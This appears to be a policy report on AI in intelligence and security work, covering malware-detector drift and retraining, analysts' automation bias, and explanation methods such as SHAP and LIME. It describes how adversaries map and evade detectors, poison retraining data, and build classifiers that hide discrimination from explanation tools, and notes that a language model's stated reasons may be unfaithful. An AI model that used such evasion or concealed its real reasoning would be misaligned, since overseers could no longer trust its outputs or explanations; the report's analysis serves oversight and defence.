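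Many early tests did not show the resulting decline. Researchers shuffled files from several years before setting some aside for testing, so a detector could learn from files newer than those it was tested on. It had usually also seen a relative of each malicious test file, because malware comes in families of similar programs. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) instead split the files by date, training detectors on Android apps from 2014 and testing them on apps from 2015 and 2016. About 10% of the apps in each set were malware.

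The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only when precision and recall are both high. One detector scored 0.91 in a shuffled test but 0.58 in the time-ordered one. Another fell from 0.83 to 0.32. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the work, followed the first type of detector through four years of later apps. The detector's F1 averaged 0.75 in the first three months, 0.62 at the end of the first year and 0.41 at the end of the second. It later recovered to 0.55 before dropping to 0.14 in the last three months, so an agency could not have set its retraining dates by assuming a steady decline.

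Most of the harm came from missed malware. Over the four years, precision averaged 0.75 and recall 0.39. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, found an even sharper contrast in about a million Android apps. A detector trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 missed 1.7% of malware from the same period, 51% from 2016 and 2017, and 64% from 2018 to 2025. The share of harmless apps it flagged fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so analysts who judged it by its false alarms would have thought it was improving.

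Windows malware changes more slowly. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports that a standard detector's F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.905 on files from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. The losses are larger over a longer gap. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 detectors on Windows files from 2017 or earlier and tested them on files dated 2019 to 2022. The best detector's score fell from 0.99 to 0.78, and another's fell from 0.99 to 0.52.

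The size of the decline also depends on how researchers choose their files. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, ran five Android detectors on two respected collections covering the same years, and all five did consistently better on one. The compilers of that collection had counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus products flagged it. The other collection required only four, which may have let in malware that is harder to recognise. The choice of dates can also make a detector look better than it is. Chow and colleagues found that 95% of the collections they surveyed broke at least three of their recommendations. There is strong evidence that Android detectors decline, but no single estimate of how fast is very reliable.

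Adversaries do not cause all of the decline. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, compared Android apps from later years with those of 2013 and found that the harmless ones had changed more than the malicious ones. Developers adopt new features and drop old ones for their own reasons, and a model that learned to recognise the old features becomes less reliable.

Deliberate evasion is easier to see in one part of *EMBER2024* (2025), a collection of 3.2 million files. This part contains 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the collection's own detector catches 94.5% of malware in the ordinary test but far less of this group. These files were not necessarily newer than the rest, but some of their makers probably tested them before release, as the developers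 who use VirusTotal do.

Language models may lose accuracy more slowly. *Moirae* (2026) compares older detectors, trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, with a system of language-model agents that received no special training. Between 2017 and 2021, one older detector's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while the agents' accuracy stayed between 87% and 92%. But the language model is probably newer than the apps in the test and may have learned from articles about the same malware. A fair comparison would use malware that appeared after the model's training ended.

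### What retraining recovers

The extended *TESSERACT* also measures how much new labels help. Each month, the researchers picked the apps the detector was least certain about, added their correct labels to the training data and retrained the model.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over four years | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 |
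| All | 201,490 | 0.79 |

The first 1% of labels produced nearly half of the total gain. Further gains required far more labels, and even labelling everything did not bring the score back to the 0.85 seen in the shuffled test.

Retraining also seems to become less effective over longer periods. Kamol and colleagues gave one detector 400 new labels a month. Its F1 was 0.96 on apps from 2014, 0.87 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.71 on those from 2018 to 2025. That is still much better than not retraining, since none of the detectors they tested without updates averaged more than 0.36 in the last period on the same kind of data.

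Experts have to supply the labels, or at least check them. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store, while an average company can review about 80 by hand. A company facing the whole stream could therefore review 0.8% of it, just about enough for the option in the table that needs the fewest labels.

### Why espionage is different

An agency looking for spies is unlikely to get 80 newly confirmed cases a day. More than a third of the million apps that Haque and colleagues collected count as malware, whereas the NSA had seven confirmed courier phones for SKYNET. Malware also spreads in copies, so one captured file can help a detector recognise thousands of related files. A spy's way of meeting his handler may be unique to him, so when a defector exposes it, the agency gains only one example.

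Discovery also takes longer than it does with malware. An infected computer often misbehaves, and antivirus companies share what they find, but a foreign agent who never raises an alert may work for years before anyone suspects him. If *d* is five years and the adversary needs a year to find an evasion, the exposed share is 83% even with instant retraining.

That example assumes the adversary adapts slowly at first, which is realistic in many cases. While a malware author can try a new version within hours, a foreign intelligence service has to change its officers' cover stories, travel and communications, and it gets little feedback about whether the changes worked. Some of its people will carry on in the old way, and a detector can still find them.

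An agency therefore cannot use the malware figures to predict how fast a detector of spies would decline. But the figures do show that a detector can miss more and more threats while its false alarms stay rare, and that retraining depends on a supply of correct labels. Both problems are a greater concern for an agency with fewer labels.

### The price of each remedy

More frequent retraining helps when correct labels arrive quickly. If they don't, the agency may have to train on provisional ones. Pendlebury and colleagues chose apps at least a couple of years old partly because earlier research had found that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. A model retrained every week would therefore learn from verdicts that may still change.

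Frequent retraining also absorbs poisoned data faster. If an agency retrained the ship detector weekly on patrol results, the detector might learn a false pattern from an adversary's decoy ships within days. The agency could check new records before training on them, but that would also delay fixing real gaps. Adding 60 days of checking to the 60 days of discovery in the earlier example would raise the exposed share from 90% to 94%, even if retraining were instant.

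Some researchers try to reduce the labelling that retraining requires. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) tests retraining only when incoming files look different from the old ones. This approach suits a congested port, where the records of hundreds of ships change at once, but is less likely to detect three smugglers who have learned to look like everyone else. *CITADEL* (2025) proposes learning from unlabelled apps as well, because there are too many for experts to label. If that means training the model on its own guesses, an agency risks treating threats the model missed as confirmed harmless cases.

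Another option is for the model to pass doubtful cases to people instead of judging them. In the extended *TESSERACT*, this raised the first detector's average F1 only from 0.50 to 0.54 and set aside 29,391 apps for review over four years. Labelling 1,993 well-chosen apps improved F1 more. The method also depends on the model detecting when its judgments are unreliable, which the Air Force's program clearly did not do.

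Adversarial training adds disguised threats to the training data so that the model learns to flag them. *REPLICANT* (2026) reports that in tests on malware, retraining for drift did little against deliberate evasion, adversarial training did little against drift, and combining them lost some of the protection against evasion. Developers also have to guess which disguises an adversary can realistically use. They know which parts of a Windows file an attacker can alter without breaking it, but much less about which habits a spy can change without losing access to secrets.

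Some detectors offer a mathematical guarantee that small changes to a file will not alter the verdict. They typically classify many altered copies or pieces of the file and take a vote. One of the better detectors in *EXE-Bench* took about a fiftieth of a second per file, while a version with such a guarantee took about three seconds. The guaranteed version also had a lower F1 on later files, at 0.58 compared with 0.67. The guarantee does not cover large changes.

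An adversary cannot learn to avoid random selection. Random selection also finds threats that the model would never flag, which are the examples that retraining needs. Whether it is practical depends on the base rate. Suppose reviewers check 80 random cases a day and the detector misses half of all threats. If one app in ten is malware, they will find about four missed threats a day. If one person in 100,000 is a threat, they will find a missed one about every seven years, after looking into the lives of some 200,000 people. For counter-espionage, random checks make more sense within a small group, such as staff with access to a particular secret.

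A combination of different detectors is harder to evade than a single one, because a change that fools one may not fool another. Kamol and colleagues combined evidence from an app's code, its behaviour when running and the structure of its internal function calls. Without retraining, the combination raised the best F1 on apps from 2018 to 2025 from 0.36 to 0.48. But with 400 new labels a month, it did no better than the evidence from code alone.

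Separate models for the three kinds of evidence agreed well on apps from 2014, but on apps from 2024 they agreed less often than chance would predict. When they disagree, someone has to decide which one to trust. Collecting all three kinds of evidence is also difficult. Kamol and colleagues had to drop about 640,000 of their 1.5 million apps because at least one kind was missing. An agency cannot drop a suspect because it lacks his bank records, and obtaining them would mean intruding further into his life.

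Human-written rules need the fewest examples. If a defector reveals that smugglers now meet beside a particular lighthouse, an analyst can write a rule that flags every ship stopping there, and it can take effect the same day. A model could learn little from that one case. However, Kamol and colleagues note that hand-made malware signatures, which are rules of this kind, take substantial effort and often fail against disguised or fast-changing programs. The lighthouse rule will also flag fishing boats, and once the smugglers hear about it, it becomes useless and someone has to remember to remove it.

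Drift also affects human-readable rules that a model learns. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) finds that these rules change as malware changes, and in different ways for different families. But an analyst can at least see which rule changed. A compromise is to have people choose the features a model uses. The most durable detector in *EXE-Bench* used features that experts had designed from their knowledge of Windows programs, while most of the others learned from raw bytes.

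An agency with few confirmed threats would probably benefit more from rules and a modest amount of random checking than from retraining its models more often. For malware, where labels are plentiful, regular retraining on well-chosen cases has the strongest evidence.

### Whether AI speeds up the adversary

Software can already do much of the work of finding ways to evade a detector. Ponte and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which makes variants of a malicious file, keeps those the detector scores as least suspicious and varies them again. They limited it to 500 queries to the detector per attack. On a scale where 1 means a detector withstood every attack, the best one scored 0.80, but many scored below 0.20. A computer can make 500 queries in minutes if the detector is fast. However, Ponte and colleagues did not compare the search with a human attacker's work, so their benchmark does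 not show how much time the software saves.

How much time AI saves an adversary depends on how he spends it. A malware author spends it writing variants and testing them on his own computer, and AI tools could do both. The smuggler who probed the ship detector needed 20 real trips to map its boundary. If each trip takes a week, he needs 140 days, and a program that plans the next trip in a second instead of an hour hardly changes that. AI would help him more by building a better imitation of the detector, so he could find a safe route with five trips instead of 20. Then *a* would fall from 140 days to 35, and an agency that retrained every 90 days would go from never being exposed to being exposed 61% of the time.

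The agency can use AI too, most usefully to shorten *d*. A language model could search old reports for cases that resemble a newly discovered evasion and suggest labels for them. But the delay may hardly change if an expert has to check each suggestion from scratch.

### Finding out who is ahead

An agency could estimate its position by recording, for every evasion it discovers, when the adversary first used it, when someone noticed it, and when an update first caught it. The time from first use to that update is the period of exposure. The time from the previous update to first use is an upper limit on *a*, since the adversary may have waited before using the evasion.

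The agency should also keep a copy of every past version of its model. When a tip-off or a defector reveals a threat, the agency can run the original records of that threat through every version. If this year's version would have caught no more of the newly revealed threats than last year's, retraining has not helped against them. If the older version would have caught more, the updates may have opened gaps, perhaps because of poisoned data. The agency should leave out threats that the current model found itself, because including them would favour that model.

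To see whether AI has helped the adversary, the agency could check whether *a* became shorter after the relevant tools appeared. It would need to compare periods with the same retraining schedule, because an adversary who faces more frequent updates has less time to wait before using an evasion.

A cyber agency such as Canada's CSE might collect enough cases for all this within months. A counter-espionage service that learns of two spies a year would need a decade to collect 20 cases. If the current model caught 12 of those spies and an older one caught nine, the difference could easily be luck.

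## Whether analysts catch the machine's mistakes

An agency that cannot keep its detector up to date depends more on the analysts who read the alerts. Those analysts can accept bad output (automation bias) or reject the machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement (algorithm aversion).

Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to faults in the automated tracking and identification systems and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the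 ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Automation bias can also lead people to do nothing because a system has raised no alert. A reviewer who sees only the alerts cannot correct those errors.

### What a good reviewer adds

In the running example, a detector searched 10 million records and raised about 10,090 alerts, of which 90 were real. Suppose analysts read every alert and keep 80% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. That leaves about 570 cases, of which about 72 are real threats, so precision rises from 0.9% to about 13%. But the analysts have thrown out 18 real threats, in addition to the 10 that the detector missed.

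The gain in precision depends on two rates. Let *h* be the share of real alerts that the reviewer keeps and *k* the share of false ones:

odds after review = odds before review × h / k

Here *h*/*k* is 16, which turns odds of 90 to 10,000 into odds of 72 to 500. A reviewer who keeps half of each kind has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however long they spend reading.

| Reviewer | Real alerts kept (of 90) | False alerts kept (of 10,000) | Precision |
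|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 72 | 500 | 13% |
| Approves almost everything | 88 | 9,000 | 1% |
| Dismisses almost everything | 45 | 200 | 18% |

The reviewer who dismisses almost every alert has the highest precision but misses half the real threats. An agency that judged its analysts by precision alone would reward this reviewer, and would discover the missed threats only if someone rechecked the dismissed alerts.

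Careful human review that loses 18 threats is far easier to justify before an intrusive step such as surveillance than before another reading of the file. The earlier assumptions were that missing a threat is 1,000 times as bad as reading a file unnecessarily, and that mistaken surveillance is 100 times as bad. Suppose one unnecessary reading counts as one unit of harm. If the agency would otherwise put everyone on the list under surveillance, review prevents 9,500 mistakes, or 950,000 units of harm. The lost threats add 18,000 units and the reading about 10,000. If the next step is only another reading of the file, review prevents 9,500 units and still adds about 28,000.

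A second reader can recover some of the losses. If the agency keeps every case that at least one of two independent readers wants to keep, about 86 real threats and 975 false alarms remain, a precision of 8%. This doubles the reading, and two readers who have seen the same machine score may not be independent.

### When nearly every alert is false

In this example, one alert in 112 is real. An analyst who reviews 20 a day would see a real one every five or six working days, and might never learn which one it was.

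Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search by asking volunteers to look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, and varying how often one is present. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Someone who has found nothing in the last hundred images tends to give up sooner on the next one and to want stronger evidence before reporting a target.

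Unlike automation bias, this effect pushes a reviewer towards dismissing alerts, because real threats are rare. It would make the careful reader in the table more like the one who dismisses almost everything. An analyst with a file has more time than a volunteer with an image and can look for further information, so laboratory results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in an intelligence agency.

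With a very reliable tool, the problem is instead over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the same holds for translation software, improving it from 90% to 99% correct would leave fewer mistakes, but linguists might catch a smaller share of them.

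### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a national security setting. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether the aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

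Respondents completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In the test rounds, part of each aircraft was hidden and respondents had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested. About half the advice was wrong.

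Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people changed their answer. After advice from AI, the chance of switching was 19% among people least familiar with AI, 29% among those with middling familiarity and 22% among the most familiar. The researchers interpret this pattern as beginners' overconfidence: people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know more recognise its limits.

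Harder rounds, which gave people less time and hid more features, also raised switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points. People who had got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. People with more trust in AI were substantially more likely to follow the algorithm when told it was well tested, but this made little difference to people who distrusted AI in general.

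But switching measures reliance, and it includes people who moved from a wrong answer to a right one. The respondents also did barely better than chance at the task, so they had little to lose by taking advice. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, and guessing between two options would give 2.5.

A supplementary analysis is more informative because it separates helpful switches from harmful ones. Among people with low practice scores, the share of switches that corrected an error rather than creating one was around 50% for those with the least background in AI and nearly 70% for those with the most. That suggests knowledge of AI can help people choose when to accept its advice, even when they are not very good at the task.

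### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university.

The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a person could work out the right answer from what was visible. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all these rounds, and the general public did so in 9.0%. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the bad advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and background in AI.

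This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but it does not show that their training made the difference. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the test. They were also much better at the task, answering 77% of practice questions correctly, compared with 52% for the public. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can show how the cadets would have done without their training. The cadets made only 20 of these errors, so their error rate is imprecise.

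Kahn and colleagues report that rejection of correct AI advice was much more common, at about 45% of rounds in both groups. That figure is probably too high. The totals behind it roughly match a count of every easier round with AI advice, including rounds in which the person had already answered correctly. If the researchers counted that way, many of the apparent rejections were agreements, and the similar figures would be weak evidence about whether the cadets were as averse to good advice as the public.

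Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust, but half the advice was wrong regardless of the description, which the cadets could not have known. Analysts would likewise be unable to tell whether an AI tool deserved the accreditation that Hughes and colleagues propose. Accreditation would help if it was deserved, but otherwise it would make bad output more persuasive.

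Neither sample consisted of intelligence analysts. Analysts know their subject, can often consult other sources, and have to defend their conclusions to colleagues, all of which should help them resist bad advice. But each participant judged only ten aircraft, whereas an analyst may use the same tool for years, clear hundreds of alerts a week and rarely find out which decisions were wrong. Analysts, too, will probably rely more on a machine when they are less skilled or the case is harder, but the percentages from these experiments cannot be assumed to apply to them.

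### Explanations and first answers

Showing analysts why the machine raised an alert may help them catch its mistakes. But Kahn and colleagues write that explanations can make misplaced trust more likely if they are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort to follow, especially for people who know little about AI. Citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, they report that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

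The ship detector from earlier in the report shows how this could happen. Suppose it flags a ship and gives as the reason that its transmitter was off for six hours. The analyst checks the log and finds that this is true. She feels she has verified the alert, but she has only confirmed what went into the score. The explanation would be just as accurate for an honest ship with a broken transmitter. She would learn more by checking for a repair record at the next port.

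Another remedy is to have analysts record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In both aircraft experiments, people answered before they received advice. This may have given them a reason to question bad advice, but no group received the advice first, so the experiments did not test whether this order reduces errors. Answering first might even increase algorithm aversion, because people may defend a wrong answer they have already given.

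In an alert queue, the analyst already knows that the machine has flagged every file. To get an independent first judgement, an agency would have to mix in some files that the detector had not flagged and hide the scores until the analyst had decided. This is simpler with written assessments, because an analyst can write down the main conclusion before opening the machine's draft. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments, according to Government Executive (2026), and analysts could easily end up reading the machine's draft before reaching their own conclusion.

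### Checking prose

The aircraft task had two possible answers, and respondents could see at once whether the advice agreed with their own. A reader of a machine-written draft does not know how many errors it contains or where they are. The aircraft experiments are therefore weaker evidence about language models than about alerts.

A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Trust but Verify* (2026), argues that intelligence work differs from ordinary uses of language models in more than its higher stakes, because some of the models' tendencies conflict with what the work requires. It tests this with a system that monitors posts on X and analyses geopolitical events as they happen. The system showed weaknesses in handling adversarial content and in producing analysis. A human check would matter most for these tasks, but the reported results do not measure how many of the system's errors an analyst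 would catch.

The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes OSIRIS, a CIA tool that uses language models to summarise open-source material and lets analysts ask follow-up questions through a chatbot. If an analyst doubts a summary and asks the chatbot whether it is right, the answer may repeat any mistake in the summary. Opening the source article takes longer but gives her independent evidence.

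Adding a person to an imperfect machine does not guarantee a better result. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* reports three experiments in which people and an AI system classified images separately and together. The AI did better than the people. People improved when they could delegate images to the AI, but the combination still did not beat the AI alone. An analyst who has only the information the model had may also fail to improve on the model's results.

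Senior officials who receive the finished assessment are poorly placed to catch what the analyst missed. Hughes and colleagues found that these officials' technical knowledge of AI varied greatly, and recommend basic training for them, with short optional briefings before high-stakes decisions that rest on AI. They expect that officials may want less assurance as they become more comfortable with AI, and that the briefings may eventually become unnecessary. There is reason for caution about that, because an official's comfort with a tool is no evidence that the tool is accurate, and in the nine-country experiment reliance on AI rose with familiarity before it fell.

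Organisations can be too quick to reject AI as well as too quick to accept it. The managers who banned generative AI, a decision SCSP criticises, did so partly because they doubted how much it could add to the work of highly trained analysts. The bans count as algorithm aversion only if the tools would have improved that work.

### Which tasks to hand over

Checking a machine's work takes skills that analysts learn by doing the work themselves. A junior analyst learns to notice a missing caveat partly by leaving one out and having a senior colleague ask about it. If software writes the first draft, those conversations may happen less often. The experienced analysts who review drafts today learned without the software, so an agency could run well for years before it found that their successors were worse at spotting errors.

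*Judgment Under Tempo*, a related essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and easily readable results can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. These pressures rarely cause an immediate error, so a short trial of a new tool might not reveal them. Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, argues from professional experience, and confirming the claim would require measurements over several years.

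In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate because they cannot do it themselves. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so an intelligence service collects information about them (sensing) and works out what it means (sense-making). An analyst who gives part of that work to AI is therefore delegating a task that decision-makers have already delegated to her. The distinction also suggests that she should be more careful when delegating sense-making. A transcription error can mislead her, but she still decides what the conversation means. If AI drafts the conclusion, she has handed over part of that decision as well.

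The time a check takes is a practical guide to whether analysts will catch the machine's mistakes. *The Incalculable Element* (Brown, 2024) describes how agencies use machine learning to spot irregularities in overhead surveillance. An analyst can often look at the marked part of an image in seconds. Checking a summary of fifty reports takes far longer, because she has to go back to the reports.

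Hughes and colleagues cite a US estimate that AI could save each analyst more than 45 days a year by helping with tasks such as transcription and research. If these are eight-hour days, that is roughly an hour and a half per working day. A manager who has already planned around that saving will be tempted to shorten any checks that reduce it.

### A check or a signature

Human review, like a second automated test, adds most when it draws on evidence the machine did not use, and analysts need enough time to consult that evidence. For example, a malware analyst can run a suspicious file on an isolated computer and watch what it does. An analyst who looks at the travel records behind a suspect's high score and agrees that they look unusual may add little, even if she is conscientious, because the machine has already used those records.

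The analyst also needs to be able to reject an alert. If managers treat every rejected alert as a possible scandal and every accepted one as routine, accepting is safer for her career. Standing orders can also push her to accept. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an organisation tells its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedure. They think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to review Lavender's targets were probably wrong. In their view, its use reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. A careful reviewer cannot make up for a threshold that is too low if the rules require action on everything above it.

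Formal standards do not guarantee a real check either. *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion piece on analytic methods in The Cipher Brief, warns that tradecraft can become a "performative" exercise. It focuses mainly on bureaucracy, but the CIA's planned tools could add to the problem because they would both help write drafts and check them against tradecraft standards. A draft could then pass every formal test before any person had compared its claims with the sources.

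An agency can check its own records for signs that analysts are missing the machine's mistakes. If 99% of alerts are false and a reviewer rejects only 2% of them, the review is not working. A high rejection rate proves little by itself, because a reviewer who dismisses almost everything would also have a high rate. The agency also has to know how many of the rejected cases were real, which requires giving analysts some cases whose answers it already knows.

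### A trial with working analysts

The most useful experiment would take place inside an agency, with analysts working on their usual kind of material. It would randomly assign them to three groups. The first would review files without a machine score, the second would see the score first, and the third would record a judgement before seeing the score and could then change it. All three would review the same mix of old cases, including real threats that the agency had confirmed by other means. Each group should include both newcomers and analysts who had used such tools for years.

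Real threats would have to be as rare in the trial as they are in the normal queue, so the trial would take a lot of analyst time. To distinguish reviewers who keep 80% of real threats from reviewers who keep 65%, each group would need to make at least 140 decisions about real threats. At one real threat in 112 alerts, that means nearly 16,000 file reviews per group. Forty analysts reading 20 files a day would need about four weeks to finish one group's reviews. The agency would need only 35 solved cases if it showed each one to four analysts in every group. A smaller group could review a queue in which one file in ten was a real threat. Comparing the share of real threats missed in each queue would show how much rarity itself impairs the checking.

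Machine-written drafts need a separate test. Some analysts would write an assessment from a set of reports, and others would start from a machine's draft of it. The agency would plant errors in the draft, such as an invented link between two events or a missing "may have", and count how many survived into the final version. It would also count the errors made by analysts working without the draft, since people drop caveats too. Half of the analysts given a draft could write down their own conclusion before opening it, to test whether this helps them catch errors. Repeating the test a year later, with the tool switched off for everyone, would show whether its regular users had lost skill.

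For alerts, the decisive comparison is between analysts who saw the machine's score first and analysts who never saw it. If both groups kept the same number of real threats and equally few false ones, the agency could reasonably say its analysts catch the machine's mistakes. If the analysts who saw the score kept almost everything the machine ranked highly and dismissed the rest, the agency could remove them and get nearly the same list.

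## How far a machine's output can be explained

Suppose a detector flags a lorry driver, an analyst approves the alert, and the agency puts him under surveillance. An inspector general reviewing the case a year later may ask how the agency built and tested the detector, why it flagged this man, what the analyst did with the alert, and why the surveillance was necessary and proportionate. Surveillance is necessary if no less intrusive step would have served the purpose, and proportionate if its harm is reasonable given what the agency stood to gain.

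Developers who promise "explainable AI" are usually offering to answer only one of these questions, why the system flagged him.

| The inspector's question | What would answer it | What a technical explanation adds |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agency build and test the detector? | Records of training data, test results and later changes | A little, if it reveals that the model relies on something it should not |
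| Why did it flag this man? | His data, the model version and the alert threshold | Most of the answer |
| What did the analyst do with the alert? | A log of what she opened, and her written reasons | Nothing |
| Why was surveillance necessary and proportionate? | The aim, the milder steps available and the chance that the alert was right | Almost nothing |

The chance that an alert is right is a technical figure that comes from testing. In the running example it was 0.9%, which justified reading a file but not surveillance. Knowing which facts raised the driver's score would not change that.

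### Sharing out the score

A feature is one input to a model, such as how often someone crosses a border. Feature attribution gives each feature a share of the credit for a score. Hughes and colleagues mention two techniques for this, LIME and SHAP. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose the detector looks for two suspicious patterns, one in travel and one in phone calls. Someone with neither pattern scores 0.01. Travel alone gives 0.05, calls alone give 0.03, and both together give 0.20. The driver has both, and the agency has set the alert threshold at 0.10.

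The credit for travel is the average amount it adds to the score across every possible order of adding the features. If travel comes first, it raises the score from 0.01 to 0.05, a gain of 0.04. If it comes after calls, it raises the score from 0.03 to 0.20, a gain of 0.17, so the average is 0.105. Calls add 0.02 if they come first and 0.15 if they come after travel, for an average of 0.085. The two credits add up to 0.19, the difference between the driver's score and the starting score.

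The general formula for the credit φ of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, *S* is any set of features that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the size of that set. The term *v*(*S*) is the score when the model has only the features in *S*. The sum runs over every such set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, so with two features it is always one half. Two features require four scores, but thirty would require more than a billion, so software usually estimates the credits from a sample.

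The credits can easily mislead someone who does not know how the software calculated them. The driver's journeys alone would have raised his score by only 0.04, leaving it well below the threshold, but an inspector who reads "travel: 0.105" may think they would have produced an alert by themselves. More than two-thirds of the total gain, 0.13 out of 0.19, appears only when both patterns are present, and the formula divides that part equally between them.

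The credits also describe the model rather than the driver. Travel would still get 0.105 if he crossed the border every week because his employer sent him. Calls would still get 0.085 if a cousin had borrowed his phone and made them, because the calculation assumes the records are correct. The credits show the inspector how much the call records contributed to the alert, but she would need to check the law and the warrant to find out whether the agency had a legal right to them.

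Attribution is more useful for finding a model's recurring errors. SKYNET reportedly flagged Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief because he travelled to conflict areas. A reviewer who saw that travel had contributed most to his score could have asked what other jobs involve such journeys, then checked the alerts for aid workers and other reporters.

### Explanations that disagree

Shapley's method is one of several correct ways to divide the driver's score, and others give different results. Removing each feature from his full record gives a contribution of 0.17 for travel and 0.15 for calls. Adding each feature to an empty record gives 0.04 for travel and 0.02 for calls.

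Even Shapley values depend on a choice of comparison group that the reader may never see. Most models cannot leave an input blank, so the software fills the gap with data from other people. If those people are ordinary residents, the driver's travel stands out. If they are other lorry drivers who all cross the border every week, the starting score is already 0.05, travel gets no credit and calls get the remaining 0.15. The driver, the model and the score of 0.20 are the same in both cases, and an agency could report whichever version looked better.

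Explanations produced after the fact can also be unfaithful, meaning they do not match how the model reached its output. LIME, one method for producing them, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records how the model scores them, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula may fit badly where the decision boundary curves sharply. Some of the copies may also describe impossible cases, such as a man who crosses a border daily while his phone stays at home.

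In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminated on real data but not on the altered data that these two explanation methods generate. The explanations therefore pointed to harmless features. A company selling a detector to an agency could do the same, so an inspector should not treat an explanation as independent evidence if the supplier had reason to hide something.

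### Counterfactuals and readable models

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have removed the alert. The driver would have scored 0.05 without the calls and 0.03 without the travel. Both scores are below the threshold, so the alert depended on both patterns, a fact that the Shapley credits obscure.

A counterfactual gives the inspector something to check. If the cousin made the calls, the alert should never have happened, and she can know that without understanding the rest of the model. But there are usually many counterfactuals. The smuggler could have avoided an alert by reducing either his hours of transmitter silence or his hours of stopping. Somebody has to decide which change to report, and reporting only one may leave out the fact that was wrong.

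Anyone can read the ship detector's formula, so it needs no separate explanation. An inspector can recalculate any score by hand and get exactly the agency's result. Short lists of rules and small decision trees have the same advantage. However, being able to read a method does not justify it. The ship detector's formula, for example, contains no reason why an hour without a transmitter should count double.

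Hughes and colleagues advise that using an opaque model may add unnecessary risk when an explainable method can fully answer the question. That is sensible, but the explainable method has to work. In the SKYNET tests, comparing each phone with the average courier was easy to describe but raised more than a hundred times as many false alarms as the random forest, which makes the simpler model worse for innocent people. The comparison does not rule out a better explainable model, and an agency should have to try an explainable model before it buys an opaque one.

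Some tasks leave no such choice, because nobody has a short formula for recognising an aircraft in a photograph or translating a conversation. A readable rule can also hide an unreadable input. For example, "Alert if the hostility score exceeds 7" is simple, but the score may come from a language model.

### A language model's stated reasoning

Language models can explain their outputs in ordinary sentences. If an analyst asks why a model flagged a shipping firm as suspicious, the model generates its answer as it does any other text, by predicting what comes next. The stated reason may be plausible yet have played no part in the judgement. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, seem to offer something closer to a record of the process.

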